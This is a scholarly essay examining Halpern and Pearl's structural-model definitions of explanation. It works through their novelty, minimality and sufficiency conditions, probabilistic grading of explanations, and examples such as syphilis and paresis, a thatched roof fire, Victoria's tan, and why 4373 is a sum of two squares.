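"The patient has syphilis" is not an explanation by itself, because in the second row the patient has syphilis but it does not cause the paresis. Adding the causal statement "without syphilis there is no paresis", or [S←0](P = 0), removes the last two rows, since the statement is valid in Scriven's model but not in the rival. In the remaining row, syphilis is a but-for cause. The third row, where the patient does not have syphilis, shows that the hearer did not already know about it. The pair is minimal because any weaker causal statement would fail to rule out the rival.

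But ψ does not always have to characterise the model, and minimality sometimes forbids it. Suppose the hearer also considers a third model possible, in which syphilis always leads to paresis. Syphilis is a cause of paresis there too, so ψ does not need to exclude that model. Minimality therefore allows "without syphilis there is no paresis" but not the full account, which adds that few people with syphilis get paresis. The hearer learns why this patient is ill but may go on believing that everyone with syphilis will get paresis.

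The 2016 conditions give quite a different result for paresis. In his paper on mathematical explanations, Halpern states them for sets of settings, but a candidate explanation there is only a fact, with no causal statement attached. Suppose the hearer knows Scriven's model and K contains all four contexts she thought possible before the diagnosis. Syphilis fails the sufficiency condition, because it does not lead to paresis in the contexts without the disposition. The only explanation left is the trivial one that the patient has paresis because he has paresis. The sufficiency condition thus brings back much of the difficulty that Scriven's example raised for Hempel. If we make the disposition endogenous, "syphilis and the disposition" becomes an explanation, though also a trivial one. If K contains only the context with paresis, syphilis by itself explains it, again trivially.

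### "With probability 0.9"

Many causal laws that people know are statistical. To include them, Halpern and Pearl add a probability distribution over contexts to the causal model itself and call the result a *probabilistic causal model*. The equations stay deterministic, and chance comes in only through the context. An explanation can then contain statements like "with probability .9, working with asbestos causes lung cancer" (the number is illustrative).

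They offer two non-equivalent ways to make such a statement precise. One is the probability of the contexts in which the first event is a cause of the second. The other is the probability that intervening to bring about the first event would produce the second. They write this second probability as a formula that can go into ψ, such as Pr([A←1](C = 1)) = 0.9, where A is asbestos work and C is lung cancer.

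The first version does not fit the asbestos example. An event can be a cause only in contexts where it happens, so if one person in a hundred has worked with asbestos, the contexts in which asbestos work causes cancer have a probability of at most 0.01, however dangerous asbestos is. The intervention formula avoids this problem because it gives the probability of cancer if people were made to work with asbestos. But it would also be true of a harmless substance if 90 per cent of people got lung cancer anyway. To tell the hearer that asbestos makes a difference, we should add how likely cancer would be without it, for example Pr([A←0](C = 1)) = 0.01.

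A statistic of this kind is true or false of a whole model, so it can remove models from K but not contexts from the models it keeps. Suppose we tell someone that Mr Johansson worked with asbestos and that asbestos work leads to lung cancer with probability 0.9. She may still think he might be one of the people whom asbestos does not harm and that something else made him ill. In that setting his job is true but not a cause, so the statistic and his job together fail the cause condition and give her a partial explanation. Even when the causal statement includes a probability, the fact must still be a cause wherever it is true in the remaining models.

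### Treating the laws as one more unknown

The definition would be simpler if a hearer could be unsure only of the context. *Thinking About Causation* (2020) represents a person's knowledge this way, with one set of equations and a set of possible assignments of values to the variables. It acknowledges that this approach cannot represent uncertainty about what depends on what.

Halpern and Pass point out in a footnote that assuming a fixed model loses no generality, because we can add an exogenous variable whose value determines which equations apply. For example, if the hearer is unsure whether a fire needs one source or two, we can write FF = L ∨ MD for one value of the new variable and FF = L ∧ MD for the other. Each of her settings then becomes a context of one larger model. Interventions have the same results in the larger model as in the original ones, so the causes in each setting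 stay the same. K is again a set of contexts, the simpler form of the conditions is enough, and a theorem proved for one known model also covers hearers who are unsure of the laws.

But the simpler conditions do not let an explanation include ψ. A candidate explanation consists of endogenous variables, and the new variable is exogenous, so the speaker cannot use it to say which laws hold. We could give the new variable an endogenous copy, but then the law that thatch burns would become an event that someone could bring about by intervention, which seems a strange way to think of a law.

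The larger model also makes the full 2016 definition of a sufficient cause harder to satisfy, because the contexts in which a cause must guarantee its effect now include some with different laws. If the modeller allows for equations under which a match might not start a fire, the match is no longer a sufficient cause of the fire, even if it is certain to start one under the true equations. This does not affect the 2016 definition of explanation.

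Probabilities are another reason to keep uncertainty about the causal laws separate from uncertainty about the context. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) assumes that the true model is fixed but unknown, while the context varies at random between occasions. Someone who observes many asbestos workers can learn how dangerous asbestos is, but not whether the next worker is susceptible. A single distribution over the larger model's contexts would mix her doubts about the law with the chance that the law describes. Halpern and Pearl keep the two separate, with one distribution over the hearer's settings and another inside each model.

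### The thatched roof

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, by Jacqueline Harding, Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard, uses the following example to argue against Halpern and Pearl's cause condition. A house with a thatched roof burns down during a drought. Bob, who lives nearby and also has a thatched roof, asks why. He knows about the roof and the drought, but not which of them matters. He also knows that neither thatch nor drought prevents fires, and he considers four models possible. In all four, the roof was thatched (R = 1), there was a drought (D = 1) and the house burned (F = 1).

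| The house burns if there is | Is the roof a cause? | Is the drought a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| a thatched roof | yes | no |
| a drought | no | yes |
| both | yes | yes |
| either | yes | yes |

(The last row follows the 2005 definition of cause, as with the fire that either source could start.)

If the first row is the truth, the roof seems to be the only good explanation, but in the second model it is true and not a cause. Harding and co-authors conclude that the cause condition always rules it out.

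This is correct for the conditions as they state them, which let K contain different models but allow only a fact as an answer. The general definition also allows a causal statement. We need one that excludes the second model and no other, and this one does:

[R←1, D←0](F = 1) ∨ [R←0, D←1](F = 0).

In words, the causal statement is that thatch would burn without a drought, or a house without thatch would survive a drought. The first half is valid in the first and fourth models and the second half in the first and third, so the statement excludes only the second model. In the other three, the roof is a sufficient cause in the 2005 sense, so the pair meets the cause condition. It also meets the minimality condition, because weakening the causal statement would bring back the second model. The "or" is allowed, since Halpern and Pearl ban disjunctions only from the fact.

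So the reply succeeds against the cause condition, though minimality makes the result a little odd. If only thatch matters, one would like to tell Bob exactly that. But this more informative answer is not an explanation, because it also excludes the last two models and the weaker statement is enough.

The pair also makes explicit what an ordinary answer only implies. On Harding and co-authors' own account, "because" asserts a cause, so hearing "because the roof was thatched" leaves Bob with the same three models. Nobody would recite the formula to him, but we can treat it as part of what "because" conveys.

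The objection still works against the 2016 conditions as Halpern states them for settings. With no causal statement, the roof fails the cause condition because of the second model, and the drought fails it because of the first. "The roof was thatched and there was a drought" passes, because one conjunct or the other is part of a cause in each model, the two together guarantee the fire in all four, and neither meets the cause condition alone. This explanation is trivial because Bob knew both facts, and it does not help him decide about his own roof. The same leniency let "they both threw" explain the broken bottle. The 2016 conditions therefore need a causal statement too, and with the one above, the roof meets their cause and sufficiency conditions.

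A similar unhelpful answer arises under the general definition. The roof and the drought together, paired with a causal statement that excludes no models, also meet the cause and minimality conditions. This pair and the one with the roof alone don't disqualify each other, because the first excludes fewer models and the second has a shorter fact. Both must still pass the novelty condition, which is a problem for Bob because he lacks the law and the condition concerns only the fact.

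## Testing whether the answer tells the hearer anything new

An answer can name a cause and still be useless because the hearer already knows it. The novelty condition therefore requires a context in K where the explanandum is true and the answer is false. An answer that fails this condition is not an explanation under the 2005 definition, and is only a trivial explanation under the 2016 definition.

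### Mr Johansson's two hearers

The idea comes from Gärdenfors (1980), who argued in *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations* that we cannot judge an explanation without considering what someone knows, and that it must raise her degree of belief in the explanandum in a non-trivial way. In his example, Mr Johansson's job working with asbestos explains his lung cancer only to a hearer who does not already know about the job. Halpern and Pearl say that a hearer who does know will not consider the job part of an explanation, and that her explanation may instead include a causal model connecting asbestos with lung cancer.

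Gärdenfors can exclude some facts the hearer already knows without a separate novelty condition. He asks whether the candidate raises the probability that the explanandum had before the hearer learned of it. If she was already certain of the asbestos job at that point, conditioning on it leaves the probability unchanged. He needs a further requirement only for facts she became certain of later, for example by inferring them from the illness. Halpern and Pearl cannot exclude known facts this way, because whether asbestos caused the cancer does not depend on who knows about it.

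### How much the 2016 version relaxes

According to Borner, the reasoning behind the 2016 change is that an explanation the hearer already believes is trivial but still an explanation. An event she believes did not happen, however, cannot explain anything to her. The definition therefore still requires that she consider the explanation possible, but treats novelty as a mark of quality.

The change is smaller than it looks, because the sufficiency condition also rules out some explanations that tell the hearer nothing new. If she has known a fact all along, it is true in every context in K, so intervening to make it true changes nothing. The sufficiency condition then requires only that the explanandum be true in every context in K. So if the explanandum is false in even one of those contexts, the fact cannot explain it, even trivially.

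Suppose a workmate remembers Johansson's job, and K is the set of contexts she thought possible before she heard about the cancer. If she thought he might not get cancer, his job does not guarantee the cancer in every context in K, so it explains nothing to her. If she was sure he would get it, his job trivially explains the cancer, but she had no reason to be puzzled.

When K contains contexts in which the explanandum is false, the only trivial explanations are therefore the explanandum itself and facts that the hearer did not know but can infer from it. For example, if the fire needs both a match and lightning, and she already knew about the lightning, she can infer from the fire that there was a match.

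### "Aha! That explains it"

Halpern and Pearl hold that a discovered fact explains an event relative to what the person knew before discovering it. People often say "Aha! That explains it" about something they have just found out, and this answers the worry that such a fact seems to fail the novelty condition because they already know it. If someone hears a crash in the night and finds a collapsed shelf in the morning, K should describe what she knew after hearing the crash but before finding the shelf.

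The reply is harder to apply when the hearer learns of the cause before the effect. Suppose a man hears on Monday that there will be a train strike the next day. On Tuesday he finds his office empty, wonders why for a moment, and then remembers the strike. He never knew that the office was empty without also knowing about the strike. To use Halpern and Pearl's reply, we have to invent such a state by removing from his present knowledge the strike and whatever he believes only because of it. Gärdenfors has to do something similar with the explanandum, since he needs a state as close as possible to the hearer's present one in which she is not certain of the explanandum.

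The 2016 version allows the strike as a trivial explanation if the man was sure that a strike would empty the office. That seems about right, but it does not account for why he said "of course". He made a new inference on Tuesday, whereas the framework assumes that hearers have already made all their inferences.

### Events that have no explanation

Every event has a cause in Halpern and Pearl's sense, even if its only cause is itself. But because of the novelty condition, some events have no explanation. Halpern and Pearl think this agrees with ordinary usage, since we speak of inexplicable events.

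The word "inexplicable" suits the television that has sound but no picture, because its owner knows of nothing that would account for every case. It does not suit the June forest fire as Carol sees it, because she knows about the heavy rain in April and the storms in May and June. Yet under the 2005 definition, there is no explanation in either case. This makes sense if an explanation is something worth telling the hearer, since there is nothing to tell the television's owner and Carol already knows about the rain and the storms.

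The 2016 definition does let us tell a baffled hearer from a well-informed one, by checking whether anything other than the explanandum explains it. A single event that the hearer considers possible always explains itself trivially, so it always has at least one explanation. For the missing picture, the only explanation is that there is no picture. For Carol's June fire, the trivial explanations also include the heavy rain and the storms in both months, which are the causes she knows about.

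### When the hearer needs a law

Halpern and Pearl's general definition pairs a causal statement with a fact but requires only the fact to be new to the hearer. It therefore seems to exclude the answer they suggest for the hearer who knows about Johansson's job.

A small model confirms this. Let A be 1 if Johansson worked with asbestos and C be 1 if he has lung cancer, and let the exogenous variable U stand for anything else that could have made him ill. The hearer considers two settings possible:

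- asbestos causes cancer and nothing else was wrong (C = A ∨ U, with U = 0);
- asbestos is harmless and something else made him ill (C = U, with U = 1).

In both settings he worked with asbestos and has cancer. The obvious answer is the pair "asbestos work causes lung cancer, and he worked with asbestos", or ([A←1](C = 1), A = 1). The causal statement is valid only in the first model, where the job is a but-for cause, so the pair meets the cause condition. It also meets the minimality condition, because weakening the statement would make it valid in the second model too. But the pair fails the novelty condition, because A = 1 in both settings. No other answer can meet this condition either, since A and C are the only endogenous variables and she knows the value of both.

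The thatched roof explanation fails in the same way, because Bob knows about the roof and the drought and lacks only the law. Syphilis would also fail as an explanation of paresis if the hearer already knew that the patient had syphilis, as the patient's doctor probably would.

Sometimes another fact can supply the information. Suppose the alternative cause is smoking, which the modeller makes endogenous. The equation is C = A ∨ S if asbestos is dangerous and C = S if it is not, and the hearer does not know whether Johansson smoked. "He worked with asbestos and never smoked" then meets all the 2005 conditions without any causal statement. She can work out from it that asbestos is dangerous. But it would be odd to allow an explanation that lets her infer the law and not one that states it.

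The simplest repair is to apply the novelty condition to the fact and the causal statement together, so that K must contain a setting where either the fact is false or the causal statement is not valid. The answer about asbestos then passes. The condition stays the same for a hearer who knows the model, and minimality still excludes irrelevant laws, such as "prayers do not cause fires", even if they are new to her.

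The repaired condition also rules out an unhelpful explanation for Bob. Under the general definition, two explanations met the cause and minimality conditions: the roof with a suitable causal statement, and the roof and drought together without one. Only the first would help him. It passes the repaired condition because the causal statement is new to him, and the second fails because he already knew both facts.

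The 2016 conditions, which don't let answers include causal statements, need the same repair, though less urgently. If we allowed such statements, the answer about asbestos would meet every condition except non-triviality. It would still count as an explanation, but it would be classed as trivial even though it tells her exactly what she needed to know.

Halpern and Pearl say that a hearer who knows about the job will not consider it part of an explanation, but the pair still includes the job, because a pair must always contain a fact that is a cause. To leave the job out, we would have to turn the law into an endogenous variable G, with C = (A ∧ G) ∨ U. "Asbestos causes lung cancer" (G = 1) then meets all the 2005 conditions by itself, and minimality excludes the job. The drawback, again, is that this makes the law an event.

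### The late meeting

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* gives a different kind of counterexample, in which the hearer already knows both the fact given as the answer and that it was a cause. Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross with him. Bob knows that his lateness is one reason, but he also forgot Charlie's birthday the week before and wonders whether that is another. When Charlie leaves the room, Bob asks Alice why Charlie is cross. She has time to give only one of two answers, "because you were late" or "because you forgot the birthday".

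Bob considers two models possible. In one, Charlie is cross if and only if Bob is late. In the other, Charlie is cross only if Bob is late and has forgotten the birthday. Bob wants to know what to apologise for. He would rather apologise for both if both matter, but not remind Charlie about the birthday if only the lateness matters. Harding and co-authors give the right apology a value of 1 and the wrong one a value of −1, and treat the two models as equally likely.

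Suppose only the lateness matters, and Alice says "because you were late". Taken literally, her answer rules out neither model, since lateness is a cause in both. But if the birthday had also mattered, Alice would have done better to mention it, because Bob would then have known to apologise for both. He can therefore infer that it did not matter. Guessing would have given him an expected value of 0, and now he can be sure of 1.

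The table gives the verdicts of the definitions, including the 2005 version with the repaired novelty condition.

| Answer | 2005 | 2005, repaired | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| You were late | no: he knows it | no: he knows it | yes, trivially |
| You were late, and that was enough without the birthday | no: not minimal, and he knows he was late | no: not minimal | allows no causal statement |
| You forgot the birthday, and Charlie would not be cross otherwise | no: he knows he forgot | yes | allows no causal statement; the forgotten birthday alone fails |

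Bob needs the second answer, but it fails even after the repair. Lateness is a cause in both models, so the answer meets the cause condition without the causal statement, and the minimality condition therefore excludes that statement. Only the third answer passes the repaired 2005 conditions, and it is false in the case described.

The 2016 definition selects "you were late", as Harding and co-authors do, but for a reason unrelated to Bob's problem. The answer passes because lateness is a cause in both models, so it would also pass if the birthday had mattered. Bob would then wrongly conclude that only his lateness mattered and apologize for that alone.

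Defenders of the novelty condition can reply that Bob does learn something new, which is that the birthday made no difference. But he infers this from what Alice left out, and a condition on the content of an answer need not cover what people infer from a speaker's choice of words. The reply is fair as far as novelty goes. Harding and co-authors also admit that the example is contrived, because it relies on Alice having no time to mention both causes.

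But Bob needs to know that Charlie is cross only because he was late. Bob already has one cause and wants to know whether there is another. Halpern and Pearl's conditions test whether something is a cause, and none of them provides a way to express "only", meaning that the list of causes is complete. Harding and co-authors conclude that novelty should not be a condition, because speakers who try to be helpful usually say something new anyway. The late meeting example supports dropping novelty as a strict requirement, as Halpern did in 2016, but the example is at least as much a problem for minimality.

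### Why 4373 is the sum of two squares

Mathematics raises the most general problem for the novelty condition, because every hearer counts as knowing all mathematical facts. Halpern (2025), in *Explanations of Mathematical Statements*, solves this problem with the "impossible possible worlds" that logicians use to describe imperfect reasoners, such as someone who sees a 200-digit prime and doesn't know whether it is prime.

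Halpern compares two answers to the question of why 4373 is the sum of two squares. The first is that 4373 = 62² + 23². The second is that 4373 is a prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. By Fermat's two-squares theorem, an odd prime is the sum of two squares exactly when it leaves that remainder. Halpern thinks the second answer is arguably better, at least for people who know the theorem.

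His first model has three endogenous variables:

- P is 1 if 4373 is an odd prime;
- R is 1 if it leaves remainder 1 on division by 4;
- Q is 1 if it is the sum of two squares.

The hearer knows the theorem, so she knows that Q = R if 4373 is prime. She does not know the value of Q if 4373 is not prime, because some non-prime numbers that leave remainder 1 are sums of two squares, such as 25 (9 + 16), and others, such as 33, are not. So she considers two models possible. In the first, Q = 0 whenever P = 0, and in the second, Q = 1 whenever P = 0. She has done the easy division, so she knows that R = 1, but she has not checked whether 4373 is prime. That gives four settings, two for each model. The two in which 4373 is not prime are in fact impossible.

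| Model | Prime? | Remainder 1? | Sum of two squares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | yes | yes | yes |
| first | no | yes | no |
| second | yes | yes | yes |
| second | no | yes | yes |

Under the 2016 conditions, "4373 is prime and leaves remainder 1" explains why it is the sum of two squares.

- *Cause.* The answer is true in the first and third rows. In both, the remainder is a but-for cause, because a prime without that remainder would not be the sum of two squares.
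- *Sufficiency.* By the theorem, making both parts true makes 4373 the sum of two squares in every row.
- *Minimality.* The remainder alone is not sufficient, because of the second row. Being prime is not part of a cause in the third row, because in the second model 4373 would be the sum of two squares even if it were not prime.
- *Possibility.* The answer and the explanandum are both true in the first and third rows.
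- *Novelty.* In the fourth row, 4373 is the sum of two squares but is not prime, so the explanation is non-trivial.

The novelty condition applies to the explanation as a whole, so one new conjunct is enough to satisfy it. The other conjuncts can be facts the hearer already knows, and they are still part of the explanation. Halpern comments that an explanation will generally leave out what the hearer knows unless it is needed to show causality.

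The 2005 definition does not give this result, even with impossible worlds. We first delete the second row, because 4373 is not the sum of two squares there. The remainder is a cause in all the remaining rows under the 2005 definition of cause, including the fourth, where we may suppose that 4373 is prime. Minimality therefore excludes the conjunction, and the remainder alone tells the hearer nothing new. The only explanation left pairs the fact that 4373 is prime with a causal statement that rules out the second model, such as "if it were not prime, it would not be the sum of two squares", but Fermat's theorem does not support that statement.

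To assess the demonstration, Halpern adds a variable D, which is 1 if 4373 = 62² + 23². If D = 1, then Q = 1 in both models, and if D = 0, everything is as before. The hearer does not know whether D = 1. Halpern concludes that the demonstration does not explain why 4373 is the sum of two squares, because it fails the cause condition, for example in the setting with the second model in which 4373 is prime and D = 1. He adds that the demonstration might well be an explanation for a hearer who considers different settings possible.

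Many people would agree that the demonstration shows that 4373 is the sum of two squares without showing why, but this does not follow from Halpern's conditions. In the setting he mentions, changing D alone makes no difference, because the theorem still applies. Changing R alone makes no difference either, but changing both does. So D = 1 and R = 1 together are an actual cause under the modified definition, and the 2016 cause condition requires only that D = 1 be part of such a cause. The case has the same form as the forest fire that either lightning or a match could start, where Halpern accepts each source as an explanation for this reason.

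The same is true wherever D = 1. If 4373 is not prime in the second model, for example, we have to change all three variables to make Q = 0, so the three together are the cause and D = 1 is again part of it. The demonstration is also sufficient, and the hearer considers it possible that 4373 is the sum of some other two squares, so the demonstration is a full, non-trivial explanation. We cannot avoid this by requiring a whole cause instead of part of one, because Halpern's preferred answer would then fail too. When D = 1, neither the remainder nor being prime is a cause by itself.

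A better way to exclude the demonstration is to object to the model. Halpern and Hitchcock advise against including logically related variables. Being the sum of 62² and 23² logically implies being the sum of two squares, and anyone who understands the question can see this. Taken strictly, the advice would rule out every model of a mathematical fact, since P, R and Q are logically related too. But it could be limited to relations that are obvious to the hearer, which would exclude the one between D and Q but allow Fermat's theorem.

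Using impossible worlds raises two further questions. One is what else is true in them. If 4373 is not prime, it has some factor other than 1 and itself, and the rest of arithmetic soon becomes inconsistent. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, who had already used impossible worlds to interpret counterfactuals about mathematics, concentrate on this problem. Halpern largely avoids it by including only the variables the argument needs.

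The other question is what gives the equations their direction. Halpern sees no real conceptual difference between explaining a fact about 4373 by its remainder and explaining a child's poor results by a year of remote schooling. He also points out that people commonly say a theorem is true "because" of something in its proof. But Fermat's theorem works in both directions, so we could equally well write a model in which a prime leaves remainder 1 because it is the sum of two squares. That half of the theorem is also much easier to prove. We can intervene on a flagpole and on its shadow to see which one changes the other. Nobody can intervene on a remainder, so the direction has to come from the proof the modeller has in mind.

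The philosopher Marc Lange objects that, under counterfactual accounts, a mathematical fact has too many explanations. Take the fact that 123321 is divisible by 37. (Halpern's paper misprints the number.) We could explain it by saying that 123284, which is 37 less, is divisible by 37, or that 123358, which is 37 more, is. We could also add the two halves of the number, 123 + 321 = 444, and use the rule that a number is divisible by 37 if and only if the sum of its three-digit groups is.

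Halpern accepts that all of these could be explanations, but only if the model has variables for the facts they mention, and it should include only facts that are salient to the hearer. If she has just been discussing 123284 and its divisibility by 37, it is reasonable to use that number to explain why 123321 is divisible by 37. Otherwise she is unlikely to have thought of it, and it should not be in the model. As with the demonstration, what counts as an explanation therefore depends mostly on the choice of variables. The novelty condition has a smaller effect, which is to remove rules that the hearer already knows. If she knows that adding 37 to a number does not affect whether it is divisible by 37, we need only tell her that 123284 is divisible by 37, just as someone who knows the dangers of asbestos need only hear where Mr Johansson worked.

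## Grading explanations that fall short

People accept many answers that fail the conditions for an explanation. In an example Halpern and Pearl take from Gärdenfors, a friend wonders why Victoria has a tan. She may have taken a holiday in the Canary Islands or gone to a tanning salon. "She went to the Canaries" sounds like a good answer. But the friend also considers it possible that Victoria went to the Canaries, had only cloudy weather there, and got her tan at the salon. In that context the trip did not cause the tan, so the answer fails the cause condition. Because this is the only context in which it fails, and an unlikely one, Halpern and Pearl use probabilities to give the answer credit for the others.

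### Partial explanations and their goodness

Suppose that before seeing the tan, the friend gave the trip a probability of 0.3, sun in the Canaries 0.9 and the salon 0.1, and treated the three as independent. Victoria gets a tan if she goes to the Canaries and it is sunny, or if she goes to the salon. She gets a tan in five of the eight contexts, and their probabilities add up to 0.343. Dividing each of the five probabilities by this total gives that context's probability after the friend has seen the tan.

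| Canaries | Sunny there | Salon | Probability before | Probability given the tan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 0.243 | 0.708 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.027 | 0.079 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.063 | 0.184 |
| no | no | yes | 0.007 | 0.020 |

To grade a candidate X = x, Halpern and Pearl delete from K every context in which X = x is true but is not a sufficient cause of φ (in the 2005 sense). They write K(X=x, φ) for the contexts that remain. If X = x explains φ relative to those contexts, it is a *partial explanation* of φ, and its *goodness* is

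Pr(K(X=x, φ) | X = x),

where Pr is the hearer's probability after learning the explanandum. Goodness is thus the probability that the candidate is a cause, given that it is true. For "Victoria went to the Canaries" we delete only the third row of the table. The trip has a probability of 0.273 before the tan is known, counting only contexts with a tan, and 0.270 of that comes from contexts where it is a cause. The goodness is 0.270/0.273, or about 0.99.

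Halpern and Pearl give the same answer a goodness of 0.9, which is the probability of sun given both the trip and the tan. If 0.9 were instead the probability of sun before taking the tan into account, the goodness would be higher, because a tan is evidence that the sun shone.

A full explanation has a goodness of 1. Halpern and Pearl say that the only full explanation of Victoria's tan is "Victoria went to the Canaries and it was sunny", but "Victoria went to the salon" also meets all their conditions. Going to the salon is a cause of the tan in every context where she went there. This holds even if she also had a sunny trip, because we may then suppose that she had not taken the trip.

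Adding "and it was sunny" turns the partial explanation into a full one. If the weather and the salon were exogenous, though, no answer could mention them, and the tan would have only a partial explanation, the trip. The television with sound but no picture is similar. Halpern and Pearl give "the tube is faulty" a goodness of 0.9 if the probability that the tube is faulty and an unnamed fault is also present is 0.1. This is right if 0.1 is the probability of the unnamed fault given a faulty tube. If the owner instead gives 0.6 to the tube alone, 0.3 to the unnamed fault alone and 0.1 to both, the goodness is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86.

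### Probability and explanatory power

To decide whether to believe an answer, the friend needs the *probability of the explanation*, Pr(X = x), rather than its goodness. Both are calculated taking the explanandum as known. Given the tan, the probability of the trip is 0.273/0.343, or about 0.80.

Even together, these two numbers also don't measure how much an answer explains. Halpern and Pearl add a variable for oxygen to the forest fire example. Suppose the hearer is almost certain there was oxygen, but allows for one very unlikely context in which some other gas fed the fire. Oxygen then passes the novelty condition, and it was almost certainly present and almost certainly a cause. It is still a poor answer, because oxygen is present every day and fires are rare.

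They therefore define *explanatory power* with the probabilities the hearer had before she learned the explanandum, written Pr⁻:

Pr⁻(K(X=x, φ) | X = x).

The set K(X=x, φ) is the same as before and contains only contexts where φ is true, so explanatory power is the probability, given the candidate alone, that the explanandum happens and the candidate is a cause of it. Suppose that on any day a match and lightning each have a one in a thousand chance of occurring, and either starts a fire. The power of oxygen is then about 0.002, while the power of the match is practically 1. Given a fire, though, oxygen is practically certain and the match has a probability of only about a half.

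Power and goodness are easy to confuse, partly because the terminology varies. *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* (2013), a paper on computing explanations, uses "explanatory power (or goodness)" for what Halpern and Pearl call goodness alone. Power is goodness multiplied by Pr⁻(φ | X = x), the probability of the explanandum given the candidate. For Victoria's trip, power is 0.90/0.91 × 0.91 = 0.90.

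Here are the results for four answers the friend might receive.

| Answer | Probability given the tan | Goodness | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was sunny in the Canaries | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Victoria went to the Canaries | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Victoria went to the Canaries and it was sunny | 0.79 | 1 | 1 |
| Victoria went to the salon | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |

The most probable answer is the least powerful because of how conjuncts affect an answer. Adding one can only lower the answer's probability, but it may make the answer enough to produce the explanandum. Mentioning the sun lowers the probability by less than 0.01 and raises the power by 0.10, so the sun seems well worth including. Power cannot be the only standard, because the salon is as powerful as the sunny trip but much less likely.

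Halpern and Pearl say there is no obvious way to resolve this tension, and they list it among the problems that need further work. Multiplying probability by goodness does not resolve it. The product is the probability that the answer is true and a cause, but it comes to 0.79 for each of the first three answers and is higher for oxygen than for the match. A hearer who wants to know what happened may reasonably choose a different answer from one who wants to know what would have led her to expect it.

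### Separate grades in the 2016 version

In the 2016 version, Halpern uses two probabilities, one for each way a candidate can fall short. For the cause condition, he uses the probability that some conjunct of X = x is part of a cause of φ, given that X = x and φ are both true. For the sufficiency condition, he uses the unconditional probability of the settings in K where [X←x]φ is true. A partial explanation meets the two conditions with a probability below 1. Halpern also prefers explanations with a higher probability given φ, but he offers no rule for combining the three probabilities.

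If K contains all eight contexts for Victoria, the trip scores 0.99 on the cause condition and 0.91 on the sufficiency condition. The 0.91 includes the cases in which the salon would have tanned her even if the trip had been cloudy. If we restrict K to the five contexts in which she has a tan, the sufficiency score rises to 1.

Separate grades distinguish explanations that fail for opposite reasons. When a fire needs both lightning and a match, the lightning scores 1 on the cause condition, because it is a cause whenever there is lightning and a fire. Its sufficiency score is only the probability of a match. The obedient gang member's shot scores 1 on sufficiency, because it would kill the victim, but 0 on the cause condition.

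Halpern also uses the grades to compare his two answers to why 4373 is the sum of two squares. He calls the demonstration that 4373 = 62² + 23² a partial explanation because he mistakenly thinks it fails the cause condition in most settings. His comparison of probabilities better supports his preference for the other answer, that 4373 is a prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. Such primes are fairly common, whereas only one number equals 62² + 23², so someone who has not done the arithmetic should think it more likely that 4373 is such a prime than that it equals that sum. Halpern presents this argument as heuristic, since the definition doesn't fix the hearer's probabilities.

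### Gärdenfors and the barometer

Gärdenfors measures explanatory power without using causes. On his account, X explains E to someone who knows E if

1. Pr⁻(E | X) > Pr⁻(E), so that learning X would have made E more likely;
2. Pr(X) < 1, so that she does not already know X.

Pr⁻ comes from the belief state closest to the agent's in which E is not certain. The explanation's power is Pr⁻(E | X) − Pr⁻(E). For ranking explanations of the same E, Pr⁻(E | X) is enough, because Pr⁻(E) is the same for all of them.

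Victoria's trip is a full explanation by Gärdenfors's standard, since it raises the probability of a tan from 0.343 to 0.91. His figure is higher than Halpern and Pearl's 0.90 because it includes the context where the trip was cloudy and she visited the salon. The two numbers always agree for explanations that are full by Halpern and Pearl's standard, such as the sunny trip.

The two definitions of explanatory power give opposite results for a barometer. Suppose that air pressure drops on one day in five and that it rains on exactly those days. The barometer falls only when the pressure drops, but it misses one drop in twenty. Learning that the barometer fell raises the probability of rain from 0.2 to 1, so on Gärdenfors's definition the fall has the greatest possible power to explain the rain. On Halpern and Pearl's definition its power is 0, because the fall does not cause the rain in any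 context, and forcing the needle up would not stop the rain.

Halpern had already criticised Gärdenfors in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (1997), written with the computer scientist Urszula Chajewska. The paper argues that the same fault lets a symptom explain a disease. If a doctor tells Bob that David has a disease and Bob asks why, Bob will not be satisfied to hear that David has its symptoms. Gärdenfors knew of this problem and called such answers explanations, though not causal ones. Chajewska and Halpern reply that all explanations are causal and that Gärdenfors's examples confuse two questions. If Bob asks why the doctor *believes* that David has the disease, the symptoms are an excellent answer, since the doctor's belief about the symptoms caused the belief about the disease.

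Gärdenfors counts the statistic "70% of those who work with asbestos develop lung cancer" as part of an explanation of Mr Johansson's lung cancer. Chajewska and Halpern think people accept this only because they assume that asbestos causes cancer. By contrast, nobody accepts "70% of the time that the barometer goes down there is a storm" as an explanation of a storm.

Their other objections concern how Gärdenfors's measure ranks explanations. It ignores how likely an explanation is, so a rare disease and a common one explain a symptom equally well if both make it equally probable. Adding an irrelevant fact to an explanation doesn't lower its score either, since the probability of the explanandum stays the same. Halpern and Pearl also object to taking the difference between two probabilities, because raising a probability from 0.500001 to 0.51 gives the same difference as raising it from 0.000001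 to 0.01, but the second explanation is far more impressive. They use the ratio Pr⁻(E | X)/Pr⁻(E) instead.

Pr⁻ is also not always well defined, because many states of belief may be equally close to the hearer's present one. When a probabilistic model generates the hearer's beliefs from a list of observations, we can calculate Pr⁻ by removing the explanandum from the list and rerunning the model. Halpern and Pearl's measure uses the same Pr⁻, so it has the same problem.

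### The most probable state of the world

Researchers in artificial intelligence mostly took the opposite approach and looked for the most probable explanation. In Pearl's 1988 version, an explanation is a complete description of the world, and the best one has the highest probability given the evidence. This requires no guess about the hearer's earlier beliefs. But it ignores explanatory power, so oxygen scores well as an explanation of the fire.

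Chajewska and Halpern show that the results also depend on irrelevant details of the description. In an example from Pearl, a patient with some symptom has a probability of 0.8 of being perfectly healthy and 0.2 of having a fatal disease, so the best explanation is that he is healthy. But if the description also includes which of eight equally likely holidays he will take next year if he is healthy, each combination of good health and a particular holiday has a probability of 0.1, and the fatal disease becomes the best explanation.

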